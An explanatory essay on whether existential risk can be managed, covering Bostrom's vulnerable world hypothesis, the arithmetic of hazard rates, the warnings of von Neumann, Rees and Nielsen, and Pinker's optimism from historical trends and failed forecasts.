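# Can existential risk be managed when one failure is enough? Human progress and the case for rational optimism

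## What has improved, and why one failure is a different kind of problem

Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that drives humanity extinct or permanently and drastically destroys its potential for a good future. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and asteroid impacts. Philosophers, economists and scientists who study the subject disagree about how large the risk is and whether people can do much to lower it.

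By most measures, human life has improved enormously over the period in which people acquired the means to destroy themselves. Some writers defend a rational optimism, the view that evidence or argument, rather than temperament, gives reason to expect that problems will be solved. Their critics mostly accept that life has improved, but doubt that this is relevant to a catastrophe that needs to happen only once.

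### Catastrophe, and something short of it

The standard definition of existential catastrophe comes from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Michael Goff's *Scale and Existential Risk* summarizes the paper's four classes. The first is human extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, civilization survives but never gets past a technological level far below what is possible. In the third, flawed realization, it reaches technological maturity in an irredeemably bad form. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity and then permanently loses what it had. Some of these catastrophes leave people alive, and deciding whether one of those has happened requires a judgment about what a good future is. Goff notes that "flawed" is bound to be subjective.

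A later paper by Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses a lower threshold, and the two are easy to confuse. It concerns the "devastation" of civilization, meaning anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know what would justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance or world government, and he thought disasters well short of extinction would be enough.

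A catastrophe that killed 15% of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today would cause about 1.2 billion deaths, far more in absolute numbers than any event in history. But about seven billion people would remain, and they might rebuild. Showing that devastation is likely therefore doesn't show that existential catastrophe is likely, though devastation could lead to one.

### The record

Global life expectancy is the broadest of the wellbeing trends. It rose from 46.4 years in 1950 to about 73.8 in 2026, according to the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026). It fell sharply twice in that period. The first fall, of about 3.8 years between 1958 and 1960, coincided with the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. COVID-19 caused the second, a fall of 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021 that returned life expectancy to its 2012 level of 71.4 years, according to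 the Pan American Health Organization's *COVID-19 eliminated a decade of progress in global level of life expectancy* (2024).

The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths for 2020–2023, meaning deaths above the number that past trends would predict. Countries reported only 7.0 million COVID deaths. Life expectancy has mostly recovered. It was 73.3 years in 2023, compared with 73.4 in 2019, according to WHO estimates in Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). Healthy life expectancy, the years a person can expect to live in good health, was still 0.4 years below its 2019 level. The 22.1 million deaths amount to about 0.3% of humanity, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation is more than fifty times higher.

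UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that the death rate among children under five has fallen by 60% since 1990, though 4.9 million still died in 2024. The rate fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but has fallen by only 1.5% a year since. At the present pace it would take about 46 years to halve, compared with under 18 at the earlier pace. Later figures may be worse, because the newest WHO statistics stop at 2024 and so, as Scientific American points out, miss the effect of American cuts to foreign aid.

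Extreme poverty has also fallen, from about 60% of people in 1950 to roughly 10% today, writes Daniel Mahler of the World Bank in *Extreme poverty*. The World Bank's *Poverty* puts the number of people living on less than $3 a day at around 2.3 billion in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. But the Bank says the decline has now stopped. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects more extremely poor people in 2030 than today unless growth per person picks up. Mahler gives a gloomier projection, in which 600 million more people fall into extreme poverty by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths.

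The recent record is worst for war. Organized violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before, according to Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026). Only one year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994 has been bloodier. These figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) adds that 65 conflicts involved at least one state and eight of those were between states, both records since the data begin in 1946. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a separate analysis of the same program's data, puts the death toll at over 255,000.

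How the battle death rate compares with the past depends heavily on the starting year. Human Progress, a site that argues for optimism, starts its *Battle death rate is declining* at the 1953 peak of 23 battle deaths per 100,000 people and finds a fall of about 95% by 2016, to a little over 1. Uppsala's figures imply about 153,000 battle-related deaths in 2025, or about 1.9 per 100,000. That is less than a tenth of the 1953 rate, but about the same as the low of the late 1950s, which Human Progress puts at around 2. The two datasets count deaths slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is safer to say that the rate is far below that of the worst postwar years than that it is falling steadily.

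The long-run gains are large, but progress on all four measures has recently slowed, stopped or reversed. The slowdown matters a great deal to the people it affects. But both the gains and the slowdown are weak evidence about existential risk, for the same reason.

### What a trend leaves out

All of these series describe what usually happens to people in a world that carries on. Life expectancy shows this most clearly, because statisticians calculate it from the death rates of a single year. The figure of 73.3 means that a baby born in 2023 would live 73.3 years on average if that year's death rates held throughout its life. The calculation makes no allowance for a disaster in 2060, however likely. A world one year from extinction could have the same statistics as a world with ten thousand years ahead of it.

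The pandemic was an ordinary failure in that people could recover from it. Millions died, but the survivors developed vaccines, reopened hospitals and counted the dead, and life expectancy began to rise again. Long-run improvement has depended on people making mistakes, suffering the consequences and doing better. After extinction, nobody would be left to do better. Other existential catastrophes would leave survivors, but the damage could be hard to measure. A permanently stagnant civilization might have a respectable life expectancy forever, and the statistics wouldn't show the loss of the future it could have had.

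None of this makes existential catastrophe probable, but it does mean that answering the question requires a hazard rate rather than an average. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, provided that none has happened before it.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose the hazard rate is p in every century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − p and n centuries with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a catastrophe within those n centuries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this the cumulative risk, to distinguish it from the period risk p, and shows that confusing the two can lead to badly flawed arguments.

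If p, the chance of catastrophe in each century, is 1 in 6, the chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)^10, or about 16%. The chance of survival falls below 50% within four centuries. The 1 in 6 figure is only for illustration, though it matches one well-known published estimate for the present century.

Lowering a constant risk only delays the expected catastrophe. At 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance that it has happened reaches 50% after about 69,000 years. Thorstad calculates that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the constant risk per century would have to be below about two in a million.

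The outlook is much better if the risk per century falls. Suppose it starts at 1 in 6 and halves every century, to 1 in 12, then 1 in 24, and so on. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then 5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 × ..., which approaches about 70%. Humanity would probably survive even though the risk never reaches zero, and most of the danger would lie in the first few centuries.

Falling is not enough by itself, however. Here are four paths that all begin at 1 in 6:

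| Hazard rate per century | Sum of all the rates | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1/6 | Infinite | 16% | 0 |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 and so on | Infinite | 60% | 0 |
| Falls by a tenth each century | 1.67 | 31% | 17% |
| Halves each century | 0.33 | 70% | 70% |

On the second path the rate shrinks toward zero, but catastrophe is still certain eventually, for the reason shown in the second column. The chance of surviving forever can never exceed e^(−S), where S is the sum of the hazard rates over all future periods, so an infinite sum drives it to zero. If the sum is finite and no single period is certain to be fatal, the chance stays above zero. When S is below 1, the chance is at least 1 − S. For the halving path S is one third, so the chance of surviving forever is between 67% and 72%.

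Managing existential risk can then mean making the hazard rate fall fast enough for its sum over time to stay finite. The rate does not have to reach zero, so managing the risk does not require people to stop making mistakes or eliminate every danger. Goff describes an economic model of growth and risk in which long-run survival also requires the risk to shrink toward zero.

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum of the risks over all future centuries is finite, but a finite sum can still leave poor odds. A sum of 5 would leave less than a 1% chance of survival. Delay also lowers the odds. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century for two extra centuries before it starts halving, the chance of surviving indefinitely drops from 70% to 49%.

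The condition is also stricter than necessary for any finite horizon. The second path in the table is certain to fail eventually, but it offers better odds of survival than the third for well over a million years. A constant risk of one in 100 million per century adds up to infinity, yet it would leave about a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. Someone who cares about the next thousand or million years should want the sum of the risks over that period to be small and can worry less about the limit.

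The 84% figure also assumes that the 1 in 6 risk is known and stays the same every century. An estimate of 1 in 6 might instead reflect uncertainty about the true rate. Someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 3 would also put the risk for the first century at 1 in 6, but would put the chance of surviving ten centuries at about 51% rather than 16%. So even a good estimate of this century's risk isn't enough to work out the long-run odds, which also depend on the reasons behind the estimate and on whether the risk will change.

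The same arithmetic shows how the good trends can coexist with a grave risk. A constant existential risk of 1 in 6 per century would take roughly five years off a newborn's expected lifespan, but life expectancy has risen by 27 years since 1950. Someone who cared only about their own lifespan should therefore still choose to be born now rather than in 1950, even if that high estimate is right and the risk in 1950 was zero. At that level of risk, however, humanity would be unlikely to survive another thousand years.

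The main positions differ on whether the hazard rate is falling and whether anything can make it fall fast enough. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing or global governance changes greatly. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Optimists who argue from the historical record, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, hold that societies have long brought serious dangers under control, and that this is good reason to expect them to continue. The physicist David Deutsch bases his optimism on an argument about knowledge, not on any trend. He argues that problems are inevitable, but that people can solve them if they create the right knowledge in time.

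## The case that progress does not remove the danger

In 1955 *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to describe their country as it would be in 1980. Most expected a fabulous future, but The Free Press recalls one exception, *Can We Survive Technology?* by the mathematician John von Neumann (1955). Von Neumann argued that the technologies making people richer were also making the world unstable, and that nobody could have the benefits without the danger.

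Von Neumann thought the industrial revolution had been fairly safe because it had room to spread. Faster machines and communications mostly let people do things over larger areas, and until the twentieth century there was always more area. By 1955 the most powerful technologies affected the whole planet, so there was no room left to expand. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a defense.

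Von Neumann wrote that useful techniques lie right beside harmful ones and that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." Climate control illustrates this better than the bomb does. A thin layer of colored matter spread over polar ice would absorb sunlight, melt the ice and change the local climate, at a cost he compared to building a railway system. But scientists who understood the atmosphere well enough to bring rain to a desert would also know how to ruin another country's harvest.

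For that reason he rejected bans. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science, but the separation lasted perhaps five years at a time. A ban on a dangerous technology would have to be permanent. It would also have to be worldwide, because any country that broke it would gain an advantage, but an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

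That is uncomfortable to rely on if some mistakes are final. A civilization that gets each decision right 99.9% of the time, and can't survive a single error, has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand decisions. Von Neumann didn't claim that every mistake would be fatal, and he ended hopefully. He thought humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have a "congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble".

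The astronomer Martin Rees doubts that the dangers humanity has survived are similar enough to the ones it faces now. People have lived with storms, earthquakes and disease for thousands of years, which is good evidence that such things rarely come close to ending civilization. Rees (2013) points out in *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks* that human-made threats are new, so the short record of surviving them can't rule out a substantial risk of disaster. The worst of them are disasters for which "even once would be too often". Rees grants that nuclear deterrence worked, but only in the sense that a player usually survives a round of Russian roulette. He writes that he would not have accepted even a one in six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions to prevent a Soviet invasion of Western Europe that was otherwise certain.

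Rees's main worry now is small groups. Hardly anyone could build a hydrogen bomb in secret, but in *Existential Risks* he expects millions of people to have the skills and equipment to misuse biotechnology. He thinks terrorists with definite political aims are unlikely to release a pathogen, since they couldn't predict whom it would kill. A fanatic who believed there were too many human beings would not have that reason to hold back, and a careless laboratory could do the same damage by accident. In an interview for Vision's *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, he warns that an interconnected world will contain some reckless people, and that "their idiocies will have global range". He still thinks humanity needs these technologies to get through the century, and calls himself "a technical optimist but a political pessimist".

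In his book *Our Final Century*, Rees put the odds that present civilization would last until 2100 at "no better than 50-50". Crispin Tickell, reviewing the book in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, thought this too gloomy. The estimate is about the survival of civilization rather than of humanity, and Rees says that most of the disasters he describes, however terrible, "wouldn't wipe us all out". Some later warnings go further. A study in *The Lancet* lists nuclear war and the malicious use of AI among 17 global threats to health, and Euronews reported the scientists' warning under the title *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026).

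### The urn of inventions

Bostrom made these worries more precise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't return a ball to the urn because they can't un-invent a technology.

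His main example is an alternative history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. In the alternative history, Szilard instead discovers that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

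He would want to keep this secret. But he couldn't persuade many other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If he convinced President Roosevelt, the government might close every university physics department. Some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would find the answer on their own. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and execute people who kept them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as civilization recovers enough to make glass and electricity.

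The people in this story are no more foolish or violent than the real ones. The story differs from history only in its physics, and nobody in 1933 knew which version of the physics was true.

Bostrom generalizes the example into a hypothesis that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The death of 15% of the world's population, or a comparable economic collapse, would count as devastation, so the term covers outcomes well short of extinction.

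The semi-anarchic default condition has three features, all of which the present world shares:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** No mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
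- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't say that civilization is doomed if it is. A vulnerability can close again, for example if someone invents an affordable defense. People could also leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. He sees little promise in halting technology altogether, which would mean permanent stagnation, itself an existential catastrophe. He therefore considers far stronger policing and global governance, but only conditionally. According to a reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the idea, Bostrom treats the strength of the case for such measures as roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

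### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization. The easier a technology is to use, the less destructive it has to be to create this vulnerability, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years.

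If N people are able to use the technology and a fraction f of them would attack with it, the expected number of attacks is N × f. If people decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is about 1 − e^(−Nf). For example, if one person in a million would attack, that chance reaches 95% once three million people are able to. When a single attack is catastrophic, this is also the chance of catastrophe. For a weapon that destroys one city, devastation might take 300 attacks, and so about 300 million capable people. These numbers are only illustrative, and they assume that no attack fails or is prevented by the police.

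In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the means to devastate civilization and ordinary incentives to use them, even if none of them are fanatics. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, largely because neither could find all of the other's submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might survive almost unharmed, or believe that it would. Each government would know that the other was making the same calculation, and fear alone could lead one of them to attack.

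In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have reason to do a little damage, though none can do much alone. Bostrom's example is a worse version of global warming. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world might be facing 15 or 20 degrees of warming this century instead of about 3. Each driver, farmer and power company would contribute almost nothing to the total and would gain by continuing to emit.

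Type-0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and its inventors go ahead in good faith because they have misjudged it. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter, a hypothetical substance that would turn whatever it touched into more of itself. Physicists put the chance of this at practically zero, but Bostrom notes that calculations can be wrong, as one was before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Rees gives a better reason for confidence in this case. Cosmic rays have collided at much higher energies throughout the galaxy's history, and they have struck dense stars without converting them.

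Moral progress would help with some of these dangers much more than others. A population with fewer murderous people would be safer from easy nukes, but no safer from a mistaken calculation and not much safer from a problem caused by driving to work.

### Recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen has developed the part of Bostrom's argument about small groups. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he calls the danger a "recipe for ruin", which he defines as a simple, inexpensive procedure that an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people are likely to find one eventually if discovery continues under present institutions.

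One reason is that the barriers to mass destruction can be narrower than they look. Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the energy in a one-kiloton nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Modern thermonuclear weapons cost even less per kiloton. A crude design isn't especially hard to come by either, since at least two people worked out plausible ones after reading published remarks by the weapons designer Ted Taylor. The main protection is the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium. That barrier has held for eight decades, but another route to the same destruction might not require either material.

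People are also bad at judging what nature allows before they understand it. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. His doubt was reasonable for anyone who hadn't followed the new physics, because the bomb worked by bringing together two lumps of metal that a person could carry.

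Nielsen also imagines a planet whose inhabitants do not suspect that a recipe for ruin exists. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its deserts are grains of magnesium, each with a thin, inert coating of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so nobody has seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to strip the oxygen out of carbon dioxide and keep burning. Someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand, and the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and after that any of them could do it.

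He has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the planet might not work as described. If it does, it shows that a vulnerable world is physically possible, but not that Earth is one.

Nielsen accepts the argument that if such things were easy on Earth they would have happened by now, but only for processes that occur often in nature. This is why the cosmic-ray evidence is reassuring. He doesn't accept it for things that somebody would have to design, because there are so many ways to arrange even a modest quantity of molecules that billions of years of chance have produced almost none of them. Researchers use what they understand to go straight to the arrangements that do something interesting, including the dangerous ones.

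For the same reason, Nielsen doesn't expect people to be able to pursue good discoveries while avoiding bad ones. His example in *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) is virus design. Gene therapists need viruses that enter human cells and escape the immune system, and anyone who learns to control those properties to help patients also learns something about how to make a virus more harmful. The builders of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, tried to separate the two by excluding all viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data, and the model is very bad at producing human viruses. Nielsen thinks that further training could quickly undo this, and that medicine gives people a good reason to try. He concludes that any sufficiently deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", meaning that it serves both good and harmful ends.

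This argument gives a mechanism for von Neumann's claim about lions and lambs. It doesn't show that the harm will outweigh the good. Nielsen calls that an empirical question about the universe, and the record so far favors the good. He pictures two curves, one for the power to improve life and one for the power to destroy it, both rising as understanding deepens. The curves are a sketch, not based on data, and they leave out defense. Anyone can start a dangerous fire, but people live with that risk because they have rebuilt their surroundings with safer materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades. By 2014 this was costing the United States over $300 billion a year.

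Defenses of that kind develop only as fast as institutions do, so the pace of discovery matters a great deal. Nielsen has considerable faith that people can solve problems as they arise, and says he would probably leave this one to later generations if he didn't expect artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) to speed up discovery. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate science can therefore accept most of his argument and still see the problem as much less urgent.

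Nielsen also argues in his 2026 essay that the world's vulnerability is a matter of degree, not a yes or no question, and that it changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, though it took a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering has put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. He uses the term "vulnerable world problem" for the task of finding ideas and institutions that let people keep exploring technology without causing a civilization-scale catastrophe.

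Bostrom writes that if the urn of possible technologies contains a black ball and research continues, people will eventually draw it. But Nielsen points out that the number of possible technologies is so large that people will never invent most of them. The urn can contain black balls that nobody ever draws, so the danger depends on where people look and whether they find the defenses first.

### Why good trends don't count against it

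Bostrom grants that the effect of invention has so far been overwhelmingly positive. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial technologies and a black ball is one that destroys the civilization that invents it. After thousands of white balls, the historical record would look the same whether the urn still held a black ball or had never contained one.

The record is evidence against some versions of the argument. If industrial technology had carried a 50% chance of devastation each century, the chance of avoiding devastation for two centuries would have been 1 in 4. But the record is much weaker evidence against a danger that grows with knowledge, because most of that danger would still lie ahead.

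The danger from an easily made weapon can grow even as violence falls, though falling violence looks like the hardest trend to reconcile with the argument, since it suggests that fewer people want to do harm. The danger depends on N × f, the number of capable people times the fraction who are willing, and violence statistics reflect at most f. If the willing fraction falls from one in a million to one in ten million while the number of capable people rises from a thousand to 50 million, the chance of at least one attack rises from 0.1% to over 99%.

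Some of the other gains may raise N directly. A healthier, richer and better educated population contains more people who could follow a difficult procedure, and advances in biology that save children's lives also increase what those people can do. But such a population also contains more doctors, inspectors and vaccine developers, and we can't tell from the trends which effect is larger.

Extreme poverty, child mortality and battle deaths could all keep falling until the year of the catastrophe. Wellbeing statistics are therefore very hard to use against the argument, but they don't support it either, so its defenders need another kind of evidence.

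### What would count as evidence

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, asked for evidence for the common claim that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms. The futurist Anders Sandberg, whom Hanson quotes, had looked for such a trend and not found a strong one.

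Hanson acknowledges that Bostrom's paper doesn't claim the world is vulnerable. A missing trend is also weak evidence against a black ball, because in the hypothetical history with easy nukes, a graph of the damage done by individuals would have been flat right up to the discovery. The missing trend has more force as an objection to Nielsen. If destructive power rises gradually and has already reached smaller actors, some sign of it ought to be visible before a catastrophe. A defender can answer that capability may rise long before anyone uses it, but should then be able to show that rise.

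Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because people can invent an extreme and unlikely scenario to support almost any policy. The easy nukes scenario supports more government, while the possibility of a permanent tyrannical world government supports less. Such a tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. Hanson sees no good way to weigh these scenarios against each other, and complains that Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of governance than for new harms. This is a fair criticism of moving straight from the thought experiment to a policy, but it has less bearing on whether black balls exist.

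A deeper complaint is that no amount of safe experience could refute the hypothesis. After a thousand more white balls, a believer could still say the next would be black. Its wording is also vague. Under the hypothesis, devastation is extremely likely unless civilization "sufficiently" leaves its present condition, so if the world reformed a little and nothing terrible happened, a believer could say the reforms had been sufficient. Unless someone specifies in advance how much reform is enough, the hypothesis risks being true of any future.

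Nielsen concedes that the claim that a black ball exists isn't testable in the usual sense. No number of harmless discoveries could prove the opposite claim, that none exists, though a single dangerous one could refute it. Finding a black ball needn't involve a disaster. Physicists worked out that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb years before anyone exploded one, and biologists or chemists might likewise recognize a recipe for ruin before anyone uses it. Until then, people can study how vulnerable the world is now by asking how much a given amount of destruction costs, how many people could cause it, and how fast a defense could follow. The answers wouldn't show what all future technology will be like, but they could show whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

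Much of the disagreement rests on intuition. Nielsen finds that physicists and chemists, who have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, tend to believe in recipes for ruin, while economists tend not to. Physicists may know something relevant, but economists know more about how people respond to scarcity and danger, and the outcome depends on both what is physically possible and how people respond.

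Nielsen proposes the friendly world hypothesis as a rival to Bostrom's hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. Nielsen thinks many technologists assume something like this without arguing for it. He says the assumption made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but the last hundred years of science should have weakened it.

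He doesn't intend the two hypotheses as exact opposites, and both can be true. Future technology might make it nearly certain that a disaster will kill 15% of humanity, as Bostrom's hypothesis requires, but extremely unlikely that anything will kill everyone else.

Even a friendly world might not be safe for long. Nielsen's definition excludes technologies that make humanity's end nearly inevitable, but it allows one that adds a 1% risk of extinction per century. If that risk never fell, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years. An optimist therefore has to show that there is no black ball and that the smaller risks will keep falling.

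## The optimists' case from the historical record

In a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker grants that no one can promise there will never be a cataclysm. He argues that some of the threats people fear are products of pessimism, and that people should treat the real ones as problems to solve rather than as "apocalypses-in-waiting". He bases his case on how people have handled serious problems before, and on the harm he thinks they do by expecting the worst.

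In *The Rational Optimist* (2010), the science writer Matt Ridley attributes past success to trade. Trade lets people specialize and brings together ideas that combine into new ones, so a large trading society can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Ridley accepts that the world would be heading for disaster if it carried on exactly as it is, but he expects it to change because scarcity raises prices, which gives people a reason to find substitutes.

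Pinker also borrows David Deutsch's principle that people can solve any problem the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he calls this "a rational basis for an expectation of progress" and says a person's temperament doesn't affect what happens in the world.

### Forecasts that failed

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but nothing on that scale happened. Pinker credits better farming, the spread of democratic government and above all the demographic transition, in which people who escape poverty and illiteracy choose to have fewer children. In *Enlightenment Wars*, his 2019 reply to critics of *Enlightenment Now*, he notes that world population growth peaked in 1962 and has fallen steeply since.

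Predictions that the world would run out of raw materials have done no better. As the easiest deposits run down, the price rises, and people use less, dig deeper or switch to something else. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in ten years, and lost. He would have won over many other ten-year periods, so the bet illustrates the point but doesn't prove it.

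These failures are evidence, because a great famine would have left plenty of people to record that Ehrlich was right. They suggest that forecasters underestimate how much people adapt when a danger grows gradually and people can notice it through hunger or prices. But a new pathogen might spread without such warning. Nobody would be left to record that a forecast of human extinction was right, so we can learn very little from the fact that all such forecasts have failed.

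Pinker's most detailed example is the Y2K bug. Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so a program still running on January 1, 2000 might treat the year as 1900. Computer scientists warned that bank balances could vanish, planes could crash and missiles could launch themselves. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker was in New Zealand, the first country to reach midnight, and apart from one program on his laptop giving the date as "Jan. 1, 19100", nothing happened.

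Either the Y2K repairs worked or there had been little to repair. Pinker favors the second explanation, because many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble. He compares the programmers who took credit to a salesman of elephant repellent. Émile Torres, who studies existential risk and was then publishing as Phil Torres, disputes this in a line-by-line response, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. The news article and video that Pinker cites found much of the alarm overblown but also found "legitimate concerns". The video also reports the US Senate's conclusion that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30%.

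The unprepared countries are Pinker's best evidence, but they make a poor control group because they generally relied less on old mainframes and much of their software came from companies that had already fixed it. Their experience suggests that the forecasts of falling planes were wrong and that some of the money was wasted, but it can't show what would have happened to a large bank that left its old code alone. The Senate's verdict isn't decisive either, since a government that has spent heavily on a precaution has a motive to call it a success. Civilization was probably never in danger, but the repairs probably prevented a good deal of expensive disruption.

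Y2K therefore supports Pinker's claim that technical experts can exaggerate, but it also weakens his case against warnings. Programmers found a flaw in advance and, partly because people were alarmed, fixed much of it by the deadline, which is the kind of problem-solving Pinker admires.

Pinker thinks apocalyptic stories have a lasting appeal, from the Book of Revelation to Hollywood. He quotes the political economist Eric Zencey, who wrote that "there is seduction in apocalyptic thinking" because it gives a person's life historical meaning. Torres wrote to Zencey, who answered that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", and that people kept using it to suggest he didn't believe in an ecological apocalypse. Pinker replied in 2019 that he had quoted Zencey only for the remark about seduction and had never said Zencey thought the fears were groundless. That is true,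 but few readers of the passage would guess Zencey thought the danger was real.

Torres's more important objection is that prophets and scientists have different grounds for their warnings. The appeal of a belief is a reason to check it carefully, but checking it still means examining the evidence. A climate scientist's forecast is no less likely to be right because prophets also predict the end of the world.

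### Probabilities without a record

Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often civilization ends, so Pinker concludes that a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for such an event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Statistics on past wars or cyberattacks don't solve the problem. They often have a fat tail, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total harm, and there are too few of these events to estimate how likely the next one is.

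He also thinks the guesses tend to be too high, because vivid scenarios come to mind easily, bad news holds attention better than good news, and commentators who spread fear look serious while calmer ones look naive. Torres replies that other biases push the guesses down, the most important being that people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived.

Pinker made the same complaint about AI in November 2026. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026) observes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that this makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Four days later he appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), which covered where such "precise-sounding estimates"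 come from.

Many specialists give high estimates. Torres cites an informal survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. In a larger 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power (Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). Pinker said in 2019 that most AI researchers dismissed the threat, which is no longer a fair description. But these surveys collect opinions, so they show that the worry is common among experts, not that 10% is about right.

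Pinker's argument also works against confident reassurance, because we can't know that a probability is tiny if we can't measure it. He writes of scenarios with "minuscule or unknown probabilities" as though the two were much the same, but they call for different responses. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a danger is imaginary, but thinks that if it is real, it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Their overall estimate of the risk should be 1%, which for 8.3 billion people means 83 million expected deaths.

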